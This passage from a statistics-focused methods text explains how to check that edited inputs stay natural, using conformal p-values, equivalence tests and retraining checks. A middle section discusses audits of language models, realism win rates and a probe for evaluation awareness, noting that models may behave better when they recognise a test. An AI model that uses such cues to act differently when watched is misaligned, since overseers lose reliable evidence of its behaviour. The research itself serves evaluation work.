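A classifier will use any difference that helps, including the one the researcher introduced on purpose. If all the edited reviews are favourable and the natural ones are mixed, it can beat chance just by detecting praise. The natural set therefore has to share the intended change, so that only side effects of the editing remain. How to arrange this depends on the edit:

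| Edit | Comparison | What the classifier can still find |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile review made favourable | Natural favourable reviews | Leftover hostile phrases, awkward wording |
| Hypothesis changed to contradict its premise | Natural contradictory pairs from the same dataset | Differences in wording between the editor and the original annotators |
| Names swapped | Swap in both directions, so that each name is equally common in both sets | Names that don't fit their context |
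| Cat repainted with elephant skin | Cats repainted with other cats' fur, against untouched cats | Traces of the repainting |

The last row tests only the editing method. No natural photograph shows a cat with elephant skin, so no comparison set can separate the intended conflict between shape and texture from how unusual the image is.

Matching is rarely exact. If 30% of the edited reviews but only 10% of the natural ones concern horror films, the classifier can beat chance from the subject alone. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) corrects for this by weighting the reviews. Here each natural horror review would count 0.3/0.1 = 3 times, and each other natural review 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. If the two sets differ only in subject, any classifier has an expected accuracy of 50% under the correct weights. The weights have to be estimated, and the paper sets aside a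 larger share of the data for that. Weighting can't correct for a subject that never occurs in the natural set.

Matching edited and natural inputs too closely can also hide a real difference. If a researcher compares clumsy edited reviews only with equally clumsy natural ones, the classifier or judge will score 50% even if few natural reviews are that clumsy.

### What people notice and what they miss

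Researchers often ask people instead. In a naturalness rating, each person scores one input at a time, say from 1 to 7, without knowing which inputs are edited. The originals have to be rated too, because people use scales differently and an average of 5.1 for the edited inputs means little without the originals' score for comparison. In a forced-choice test, each person sees a natural input and an edited one and has to pick the natural one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people don't have to interpret a rating scale the same way.

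Avitan and colleagues' raters compared texts for readability, but plenty of genuine text is hard to read. If the training data are film reviews, asking raters "Could this have come from a collection of film reviews?" tests whether a text remains within the distribution more directly than asking "Is this well written?"

Pairing an original with its own edited version keeps the subject matter the same, but comparing the two shows the person where to look. If the inputs are unrelated, the person judges each more as a reader would, but differences in subject add noise. Small studies aren't very informative with either kind of pair. One person judging 100 pairs has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a score of 58% would be compatible with guessing.

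People can detect faults of meaning that a small classifier would probably miss, such as a review that contradicts itself. But they overlook fine statistical patterns. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained image generators of varying quality to produce bedrooms and faces, then tested whether classifiers could separate the results from photographs. Classifiers that received raw pixels were nearly always right, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. (That the pictures were "visually appealing" was their own impression, since they did not collect ratings.)

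Lopez-Paz and Oquab got a more useful comparison by first passing all the images through a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet and giving the classifier its features. The test could then rank better generators above worse ones. In an editing experiment, it makes sense to use the tested network's own features, as Li and colleagues' linear oracle did for outliers. A checkerboard that no person can see is harmless if it doesn't change those features, but it may well change them.

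### The realism win rate for tests of language models

Developers of language models face the same problem with whole conversations. To find out whether a model misbehaves, they often use Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. If the tested model recognises the audit as a test, it may behave better than it would with real users.

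*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studies a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model reads one audit transcript and one real transcript and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50% means that the judge cannot tell them apart. In audits that test whether a model cheats on its task, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

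Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to raise realism further by revising each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message, and a copy of the tested model criticises each draft twice and then helps to pick the most realistic one. The tested model was also the judge, comparing every audit with real transcripts, 20 from public chatbot logs and 20 from researchers' coding sessions. Each figure below comes from 147 to 149 audits.

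| Tested model and judge | Ordinary audits | Audits with revised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even at the best of these figures, the judge spotted the audit about three times in four. A second technique ran the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools matched ordinary use. In 24 coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant.

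The low win rates partly reflect what the audits are about. Many stage a crisis, such as an opportunity to sabotage a competitor, which real users rarely do. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a prompt generator made individual messages harder to tell from real ones but did not make whole audits more realistic. The judge's reasoning suggested that it was reacting to the audits' narrative structure and to the harmful scenario itself, which is an intended edit.

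Ahlqvist and colleagues held the task constant when comparing simulated sessions with real ones. They took the first user message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor recreate the rest, and compared the result with the original session. With either technique alone, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%. The judge can therefore detect differences between the simulated and real environments even when the request is identical.

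Win rates above 50% also indicate a difference. In a variant of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred ordinary audits to real transcripts in 66% of pairs and revised audits in 83%. A judge that is wrong 83% of the time separates the two groups quite well if its labels are reversed, so the audits don't resemble the real transcripts, even though they may fool Haiku.

The judge doesn't quite behave as if it gave every transcript a fixed realism score and always chose the higher one, so its win rate may not equal one minus an AUROC. In tests on Opus 4.7, audits inside real coding software won 13.6% of comparisons with real sessions, and ordinary audits won 15.8%. But when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it preferred the ones inside real software 59.2% of the time. Changing the order in which a transcript listed its system prompt and messages also shifted the win rates.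 Small differences between two win rates are therefore hard to interpret.

An audit can also become more realistic by drifting away from what it was meant to test. Judges scored how faithfully each audit followed its instructions, and for GPT-5.5 this score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 (out of 1) with revised actions. Win rates still improved among the audits that stayed close to their instructions, so drift doesn't explain all of the gains.

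### Continuing a real session

Another way to make a test realistic is to change real data as little as possible. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for at most three more exchanges, steering towards a situation where the tested model might overstep its instructions. They ran 900 audits, covering 100 sessions, three models and three situations, and checked the realism of 90 audits from 10 of the sessions.

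The judge compared each altered session and its source session with the same 30 other real sessions. Ten of the 30 contained known misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone would not give an audit away. The average win rate was 0.42 for the altered sessions and 0.43 for their sources, a paired difference of −0.012 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.015). With both versions cut to the same length, the win rates were 0.44 and 0.45. Audits that the auditor wrote from scratch had a win rate of only 0.29.

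The source sessions are real, but they scored 0.43 rather than 0.50 because of which 10 sessions and which 30 comparison sessions happened to be in the sample. This is why the baseline for natural inputs needs to be measured. Someone who compared the auditor's 0.42 with 0.50 would have blamed the auditor for a gap that already existed in the source sessions.

Lim and Neo conclude that the judge cannot reliably distinguish continuations from their source sessions. This goes somewhat beyond what they tested, because the judge never saw an altered session next to its own source. The two versions also share their opening, which is often most of the text, so anything odd in the last few exchanges has less effect on the judgment, just as a small patch has little effect on the likelihood of a whole image. Scoring only the new exchanges against the ones that really followed would be a harder test.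 The only judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also played the auditor, and a stronger judge might find more differences.

### A probe for test-like prompts

Measuring the realism win rate requires asking the model a question that itself mentions tests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead collected the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on contrasting pairs of texts. In one pair, both texts ask whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, but the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction, called a linear probe. A prompt's score is how far its activations point along that direction, averaged over its tokens.

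On a separate set of test-like and deployment-like prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. The 0.816 is probably a little high, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same set to choose the best of the model's 80 layers.

They then applied the probe to four collections of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, along with 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of those about role-playing and 37.0% of those in AI Liar. They suspect that AI Liar scored lower because its prompts are short and describe more lifelike situations.

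Unlike the classifier two-sample test, the probe scores a single prompt, and it was trained on other texts, so it can't exploit quirks of the prompts being tested. It may still be detecting something other than "this is a test". Nguyen and colleagues noticed that test-like prompts were slightly longer and more formatted, and that ordinary users' maths questions also scored as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems. Transcripts with deceptive actions tended to score as more test-like than honest ones, so the intended content affects this measure too. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations also did little to change its behaviour, and recovered less than 5% of the accuracy the model lost when instructions made it underperform. The model may therefore not act on this direction.

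### Whether the judge should be the tested model

As with perplexity and features, the main reason to use the tested model as the judge is that we want to know how that model responds. Opus 4.8 may notice flaws in an audit that Haiku 4.5 doesn't, and those flaws matter less when Haiku is the model under test. If a network can't answer questions, a classifier trained on its features can serve as the judge instead.

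A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the win rate as closer to an upper limit on awareness, and unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower limit. Conversely, a model may react to an artefact, such as an odd file name, without being able to pick out the transcript that contains it.

Using the tested model as the judge is also circular if it helped to produce the inputs. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiment, a copy of the tested model criticised the auditor's drafts, chose among them and judged the result, so the gains might reflect only what one model rates as realistic. To check, they swapped the judges for the coding audits of two models, so that GPT-5.5 judged Opus 4.8's transcripts and Opus 4.8 judged GPT-5.5's. Under either judge, both techniques still beat ordinary audits and their combination still had the highest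 win rate, but the absolute win rates and the ranking of the individual methods changed. The check did not cover the larger experiment with 149 scenarios.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a say in its own audit could in principle steer it, though they saw no sign of this. They did not compare the win rate with human judgements. One of them rated 65 transcripts by hand, but for remarks that showed awareness of being tested rather than for realism.

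Here too, a researcher can use both the tested model and an independent one, as long as at least one of them had no part in making or selecting the edits. If a judge was used to discard every edit it detected, it will rate the remaining edits well, just as GPT-2 tends to give good scores to text it was used to filter for fluency.

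## Setting a threshold and reporting the check

A realism win rate can be compared with 50%. Most other scores have no such reference value, so the researcher has to decide how few natural inputs must score as high as an edited input for the edit to count as unusual.

In an invented example, a researcher tests a sentiment classifier on 200 hostile one-sentence film reviews, changing one word in each to make it favourable. The score is the mean surprisal in nats per token (the logarithm of perplexity) under an open language model. The reference set is 999 natural favourable reviews that neither the classifier nor the language model saw in training.

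### From a raw score to a p-value

One edited review scores 5.2, and 12 of the 999 reference reviews score 5.2 or more. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at or above the edited input's score) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the reference set. Here p = (1 + 12)/(999 + 1) = 13/1000 = 0.013. This is the formula that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, use for detecting outliers.

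If the edited review were just another natural review, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 reviews, so it would land in the top 13 with probability 13/1000. The 1 in the numerator counts the edited review itself. Without it, an input that outscored the whole reference set would get a p-value of 0, which 999 comparisons can't justify. With it, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

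The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 1,000 reviews would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The researcher also has to choose the score without using the reference reviews, so the language model must not have trained on them.

A check at the 5% level flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which here means every review that scores above the 50th-highest reference score.

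### Thirty-four flags where chance predicts ten

If all 200 edited reviews were as ordinary as the reference reviews, the check would flag about 10 of them. It flags 34.

Before blaming the edits, the researcher should check whether an unlucky reference set could explain the flags. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the 5% false alarm rate is an average over many possible reference sets, while a researcher has only one. With continuous scores, the true rate for a given reference set follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(50, 950), so the rate probably lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Even at 6.4%, chance would produce only about 13 flags. With 99 reference reviews, the range would be about 1.7% to 10%, and 34 flags would be less surprising. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*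 (2021) suggests that about 1,000 reference points are enough for most purposes.

Bates and colleagues propose a correction for researchers who need more certainty about their own reference set. It raises each p-value so that the false alarm guarantee holds for, say, 90% of possible reference sets. With 1,000 reference points, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) recommends the same kind of correction for the false alarm rates of OOD detectors, because a lucky reference set can make a detector look better than it is.

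The other possible explanation for the excess is the choice of originals. If the 200 hostile reviews were mostly about obscure documentaries, they would have scored high even before editing. The researcher therefore scores the originals against 999 held-out hostile reviews. The check flags 12, close to the expected 10, so the excess appears to come from the edits.

The number of flags would also vary much more by chance if the edited inputs were not independent of each other. For example, if the 200 reviews were four versions each of 50 originals, flags would come in clusters.

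Some of the 34 flagged edits are probably false alarms. If about 25 edits are unnatural and the score detects all of them, the other 175 should produce about 9 false alarms, for a total of 34 flags. The researcher can reduce false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, and flags the first k inputs. The false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms on the list, is then at most q.

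Suppose q is 10%, the 18th-smallest p-value is 0.009, which equals its limit of 0.10 × 18/200, and no larger p-value meets its limit. The procedure then flags 18 reviews. It doesn't flag the review with a p-value of 0.013, although that value is well below 0.05.

All 200 p-values depend on the same reference set, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds in this case, but some other methods fail. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test of whether the whole set is natural, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many test inputs as reference inputs. By Bates and colleagues' formula, the rate in the film-review example would be about 6.7%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of false alarms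 that hold for several thresholds at once.

### When exchangeability fails

The p-value measures how rarely a natural input would score as high as the edited one, so it is still meaningful even though edited inputs are not drawn from the reference distribution. It is flawed when the reference reviews differ from the edited ones in ways unrelated to editing, such as length, genre or source website.

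Bilkhoo and colleagues had a related problem with counterfactual explanations. They used held-out examples to guarantee how often a classifier's set of plausible labels contains the right one. But a search algorithm had picked the counterfactuals, so they were not exchangeable with the held-out examples and the guarantee could fail. They therefore calibrated each counterfactual only on nearby held-out examples, which gives an approximate local guarantee.

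A researcher can borrow the idea by comparing each edited review only with reference reviews of similar length and genre. This leaves fewer reference reviews, which limits how small a p-value can be. With 40 comparable reviews, the smallest possible p-value is 1/41, or about 0.024, which is too coarse for testing a long list of edits.

### Calibrating the paired difference

The review that scored 5.2 is about a documentary on lichens, and its original scored 4.9, a paired difference of 0.3 nats per token. To judge whether 0.3 is large, the researcher needs to know how much the score changes between natural inputs that differ about as much as an original and its edit.

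Such near-matches are easier to find for some data than others. In natural language inference, MNLI already contains natural hypotheses that share a premise. For photographs, two frames of the same video might work. For the film reviews, the researcher searches a large collection for pairs of sentences, one hostile and one favourable, that differ by one word, and finds 399. The changes in score from the hostile sentence to the favourable one form a second reference set, and the conformal formula works as before.

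| Invented review | Original's score | Edited score | p-value of the score | Change | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichen documentary | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.013 | 0.3 | 40/400 = 0.10 |
| Romantic comedy | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.46 | 0.8 | 2/400 = 0.005 |

The lichen review is unusual mainly because of its subject, and 39 of the 399 natural pairs have a score change at least as large as the one from its edit. The edited romantic comedy review has an unremarkable score, but only one natural pair changes by as much as 0.8, so the new word probably doesn't fit.

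The natural pairs need to be examined for bias, like any reference set. Short, formulaic sentences are the most likely to have a near-match, and their scores may change less than those of longer reviews, which would make the check too strict. Pairs that differ by several words would make it too lenient.

### A published comparison with natural variation

Researchers who edit a model's internal activations instead of its input have the same worry. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Gemma 3 27B produces a statement of its confidence in an answer. One of their methods was to steer the model with a vector. To make the vector, they averaged the model's activations over 25 trials in which it was very confident, subtracted the average over 25 in which it was not, and scaled the result to 3% of the activations' usual length.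 When the model processed a new question, adding 2 or 5 times this vector at the line break after the answer raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence.

To check whether the edited activations were still natural, they compared each one with its unedited version by cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) and by the ratio of their lengths. They also computed both measures between pairs of natural activations, using 3,000 trials. The table gives the cosine similarities in layer 25, where the effect peaked.

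| Position of the edit | Steering strength | Towards high confidence | Towards low confidence | Natural pairs, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after the answer | 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Line break after the answer | 5 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Next token (control) | 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Next token (control) | 5 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

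Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all their interventions stayed within natural variability, noting that every cosine similarity exceeded 0.99. By their own figures, this is not true of the stronger steering, because all four cosine similarities at strength 5 are below the 5th percentile of the natural pairs. That percentile, 0.998, corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees. The strongest edit, at 0.992, turned the activation by 7.3 degrees, about twice as far. The length ratios, between 0.91 and 1.10, did stay within the natural range.

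The main finding probably still holds. Steering at strength 2 stayed within the range on both measures, and the paper reports effects even at strength 1. Two other interventions, which replaced activations with averages or restored the original ones, also passed the check. The paper claims the same for a fourth, which swapped activations between trials, but its published figures don't include it.

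The comparison is lenient because two natural trials differ in question and answer as well as confidence, so they should be further apart than a trial and a copy with only the confidence changed. Cosine similarity is also insensitive here. If activations from unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.998 or more, they must share a large common component that hides most of their differences. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would make the check more sensitive.

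### How often the score detects a bad edit

Conformal p-values are valid for any score, even a useless one. If the researcher gave each film review a random number as its score, the check would flag about 10 of the 200 edits, as many as it should flag if the edits were natural. Passing the check therefore shows nothing until the researcher knows that the score can detect unnatural edits.

Nalisnick and colleagues note that their typicality test can't detect another distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's own, however many inputs the researcher collects. A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so more distributions could go undetected this way.

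The practical remedy is to make some edits that are certainly bad and count how many the check flags. They should be the same size as the real edits, because a score that detects a wholly scrambled review may still miss one wrong word. In the film-review example, the researcher makes 100 of them, 25 of each kind:

| Deliberately bad edit | Flagged at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 24 of 25 |
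| Sentiment word replaced by the wrong part of speech | 19 of 25 |
| Phrase from a recipe inserted | 14 of 25 |
| Praise that the rest of the sentence contradicts | 5 of 25 |

The score detects 62% of cases overall, but only 20% of those where changing "worst" to "best" leaves praise next to a complaint (95% interval about 7% to 41%). The lower rate matters more because this kind of edit can easily create such a mismatch.

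The number of unnatural edits implied by the 34 flags depends on the detection rate. If the score detected every unnatural edit, there would be about 25. At a detection rate of 62% there would be about 42, and at 20% about 160. The researcher has to report the detection rate for the kind of fault the edits are likely to have, or readers will assume the most reassuring number.

### Testing against a margin

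Suppose the check had flagged 11 edits instead of 34. That non-significant result would not show that the edits are natural, because it could also come from too little data. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* makes this point about the life and natural sciences, where papers routinely report such results as "no difference".

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends a procedure that can support a claim of no meaningful difference. The researcher first chooses upper and lower margins based on the smallest difference that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper margin and one to rule out a difference below the lower margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the difference is too small to matter by that standard. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside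 the margins.

For the film reviews, the contradictory edits raised the mean surprisal by 0.3 on average, the smallest increase of the four kinds, and the researcher sets the margin at half that, ±0.15. The paired differences of the 200 edits average 0.08 more than those of the natural pairs. If they have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 90% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.13. The difference is significantly above zero, but the edits pass because the whole interval is inside the margin. With only 20 edits and the same average, the interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.23. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the edits would rightly fail the equivalence test, because 20 are too few to show that the difference is within the margin.

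A margin's usefulness depends on the score it applies to. If the score did not respond to contradictions at all, its average rise on contradictory inputs would be near zero, and no sensible margin would exist.

Researchers can also test whole distributions instead of one average. Kernel tests use the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more similar inputs are to others in their own set than to inputs in the other set. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) assumes that two distributions are within a tolerance and looks for evidence against this. If the test finds none, the paper interprets the result as "within tolerance", not "identical". That still seems generous for a small sample, which would rarely contain enough evidence either way. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) instead assumes that the distributions differ by at least the tolerance,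 so a sample too small to provide evidence against this fails the check.

An average can hide a few very bad edits. If 10 of 200 edits each raise the score by 1.6 and the other 190 match the natural pairs, the average increase is also 0.08. The researcher should therefore set a second margin for the share of flagged inputs, say 10%, which is twice the natural rate. The film reviews exceed this margin, with 34 of 200 inputs flagged (17%), although their average passed.

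### Errors that make edits look more natural

A check that flags only high surprisal misses repetitive text. Suppose a rewriting model had turned one review into "a great film, a great film, a great film" and only 4 of the 999 reference reviews scored as low or lower. Its ordinary p-value would be 0.996, so the check would pass it. Counting the reference reviews that scored as low or lower gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005. A two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the two, here 0.010. In the invented data, 4 of the 200 edits are in the lowest 2.5% of the reference distribution, where chance would put 5, so excessive predictability isn't a problem.

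Choosing the score after seeing its results causes another error. Suppose the researcher tries five unrelated scores on 200 natural edits and reports the one with the fewest flags. Each score should flag about 10 edits, but the lowest of the five counts will typically be about 6. If some of the edits are bad, picking the lowest count also tends to select the score that misses the most of them.

It is no safer to choose the score that flags the most inputs. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (Bai and Jin, 2024) considers researchers who use conformal p-values to pick out promising cases, such as drug candidates, and choose the score that yields the longest list. This choice depends on the reference and test data in different ways, so their scores are no longer exchangeable. In experiments, this led to a "drastic violation" of the false discovery rate guarantee. The paper proposes a method that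 builds the choice into the p-values. An editing researcher can more simply choose the score by its detection rate on the deliberately bad edits, and only then score the real ones.

Filtering produces the most misleading figures. If the researcher discards the 34 flagged reviews and reports that the check flags none of the remaining 166, the result is guaranteed by the filtering. An unfiltered set of 166 natural reviews would produce about 8 flags. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a guarantee for prediction intervals can fail for cases someone has selected, and that calibrating only on reference points that pass the same selection rule can restore it. By the same logic, the researcher should also discard the 49 reference reviews above the threshold and compare the 166 edits with the remaining 950. A cleaner approach is to set the filter's threshold on separate data, or to assess the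 filtered set with a score that was not used in the filtering.

Some filtering happens inside the editing tool and is easy to overlook. Suppose a program generates ten candidate edits per review and keeps the one with the lowest surprisal. If the candidates were independent natural reviews, the kept ones would almost never be flagged as too surprising, but about 22% of them would fall in the lowest 2.5% of the reference scores, so a two-sided check would reveal the selection. Real candidates are variants of one sentence, so the effect would be smaller.

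### What to report

With the invented example filled in, a report of the check would include:

- **Reference set:** 999 natural favourable one-sentence reviews from the same source as the classifier's training data, held out from the training of both models, and 399 natural pairs for the paired differences.
- **Scoring model:** the language model's name and version, the exact text format it received, and whether it had any part in writing or filtering the edits.
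- **Direction of the score:** mean surprisal in nats per token, where higher means more unusual, with the lowest 2.5% checked as well (4 edits, 5 expected).
- **Threshold:** a conformal p-value of 0.05, fixed before scoring the edits. It flagged 34 of 200, where chance predicts 10, and the margin was 20.
- **Detection rate on known bad edits:** 62 of 100 overall, but 5 of 25 for contradictory praise.
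- **Results with and without flagged inputs:** the classifier changed its answer on 148 of all 200 reviews (74%) and on 124 of the 166 unflagged ones (75%).

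## Whether an unfamiliar input has changed the test's conclusion

In the film-review example, the classifier changed its answer on 24 of the 34 flagged reviews (71%) and on 75% of the others. These similar rates don't show why the classifier changed its answer on the flagged reviews. It may have responded to the new sentiment word as it learned to in training, or it may have reacted more or less arbitrarily to an odd sentence. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with edits that remove features.

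### Lost information and distribution shift

Many methods rank an input's features by how much a model's answer depends on them. A common way to grade such a ranking is to delete the top features and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy falls both because the model has lost information and because the edited inputs no longer resemble its training data. To separate these causes, they also deleted the top-ranked features from the training images and trained a new network from scratch on the edited images. They call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

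One test replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% on these pictures, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures edited this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information for that accuracy, so at least 63 of the 76 points that the first network lost had some cause other than missing information.

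Hooker and colleagues ran a second test on artificial data, so that they knew which features mattered. Each input had 16 numbers. Four contained a weak signal that determined the label, and all 16 contained shared noise about ten times as strong. When they deleted the 12 numbers without signal first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone.

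Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as an error because it makes a useless ranking look good. But a linear model fitted to such data would normally use all 16 numbers, since weighing them against one another cancels the shared noise. Deleting the 12 leaves noise that the original model used them to cancel, whereas a retrained model can cancel it with the remaining four. Retraining therefore shows which features the task requires, and these aren't always the features the original model uses.

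### Answers that the training data did not determine

Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there are not two causes to separate, because including the edited inputs in the training distribution would have produced a different model. They worry instead, as with the mask token, that the response to an unfamiliar input may not reflect what the model learned.

In their example of a sentiment classifier for single words, masking the only word makes every test input identical, so the classifier gives all of them the same probability. Suppose two such classifiers both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "superb", measured as the drop in probability when it is masked, is then 0.05 for the first classifier and 0.75 for the second, even if the two agree on every real word.

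Hooker et al. and Hase et al. both conclude that the model should see edited inputs during training, but they use the test for different purposes. Hooker et al. want to know whether the removed features were informative, which they can learn by training a new network. Hase et al. want to explain the decisions of one particular model, so they object to judging it by another model's behavior.

### Agreement between separately trained copies

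The mask example suggests a direct check: training copies of the classifier on the same data with different random seeds. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. The copies should respond alike to an edit if the response comes from the data, and often disagree if it comes from chance.

Suppose the researcher trains five copies of the film-review classifier and compares their answers in pairs. On average, two copies agree on 96% of the original reviews, 94% of the unflagged edits and 70% of the flagged ones. If the copies guessed at random on a share g of the flagged reviews and agreed on the rest, they would agree on 1 − g/2 of them, so 70% agreement would mean they guessed on about 60%.

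Guessing on this scale could produce the reassuring 71%. If the classifier guessed on 60% of the flagged reviews, it would change its answer on about half of those, or 30% of all flagged reviews. If it also changed its answer on the remaining 40%, the total would be about 70%. The flagged and unflagged reviews would then have similar rates for different reasons.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the copies share an architecture and training settings as well as training data. Fine-tuned copies usually share their pretrained weights too, so a new seed changes only the added classification layer and the randomness of the fine-tuning. The copies may also default to the same answer. If most training reviews were favourable, all five might classify any unrecognisable sentence as favourable.

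Models trained with different seeds also normally show some disagreement on natural inputs that are hard to classify, so the researcher should compare the flagged edits with natural reviews of mixed opinion, on which a well-trained classifier is also unsure. Retraining a large language model from scratch with new seeds is too expensive for almost anyone but its developer, but a researcher can often repeat the fine-tuning.

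### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removing words matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI (premise-hypothesis pairs) and on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment). They then compared five ways of removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from each test input, using accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the inputs were.

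| Method | What replaces the removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Nothing, but the other tokens can't draw on it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A special token | One of the two best |
| Slicing out | Nothing, and the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points behind the attention mask |
| Zero vector | A list of zeros in place of the token's features | Up to 10.45 points behind the mask token |
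| Marginalising | Words proposed by a language model, with the predictions averaged | Often more than 10 points behind the best |

Every method removes the same tokens, so the loss of the original words can't explain the differences between the methods' results. For example, the 10.45-point gap between the zero vector and the mask token for BERT on SST-2 must come from how the model responds to the replacements.

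They then tried counterfactual training, which adds a damaged copy of every training input with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on damaged test inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary test inputs fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Counterfactual training also changed the scores used to grade explanations. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after removing the words an explanation picks out, so higher is better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, explanations found by random search scored 55.78 with ordinary models and 31.62 with counterfactually trained ones. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. On SNLI, it rose from −1.54 to 15.38 with counterfactual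 training.

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the ordinary models' scores, because it is easier to find words whose removal sends a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the edited text is unfamiliar to the model. The comprehensiveness result might instead arise because counterfactual training teaches a model to predict from whichever words remain, so that removing a few lowers its confidence less. The sufficiency result fits Hase and colleagues' explanation better. Its negative value means that ordinary models were slightly more confident when given a few selected words than when given the whole text, which is hard to justify by the meaning of those words.

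Accuracy is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity because an edit can also lower accuracy by changing what the text means. This probably happened with marginalising, which had among the lowest accuracy of the five methods even though it is the only one that fills the gaps with ordinary words. Fluent text is unlikely to be less familiar to BERT than text full of mask tokens, but the new words can change the meaning. For example, filling the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" can reverse a prediction that a mask would not have changed.

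In principle, marginalising is the conditional replacement that Sarpong and Commey describe. Averaging over all suitable words, weighted by their probability, would give the prediction based on the remaining words. Hase and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 samples and found that 10 worked best, so the weakness is probably in the words proposed rather than the number of samples.

Accuracy can also stay high on very strange inputs. For example, a classifier that relies on a single word will keep its accuracy when an edit garbles all the others. When an edit is meant to change the right answer, such as replacing "eating" with "drinking", accuracy depends on whether the researcher assigned the correct new label.

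### Harmless and pernicious changes to activations

Researchers who edit a network's internal activations have the same problem, but they can follow the effect of an edit through the later layers. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an edited activation divergent if natural inputs of the intended class never produce it. They found that three common editing methods all moved language models' activations away from the natural distribution.

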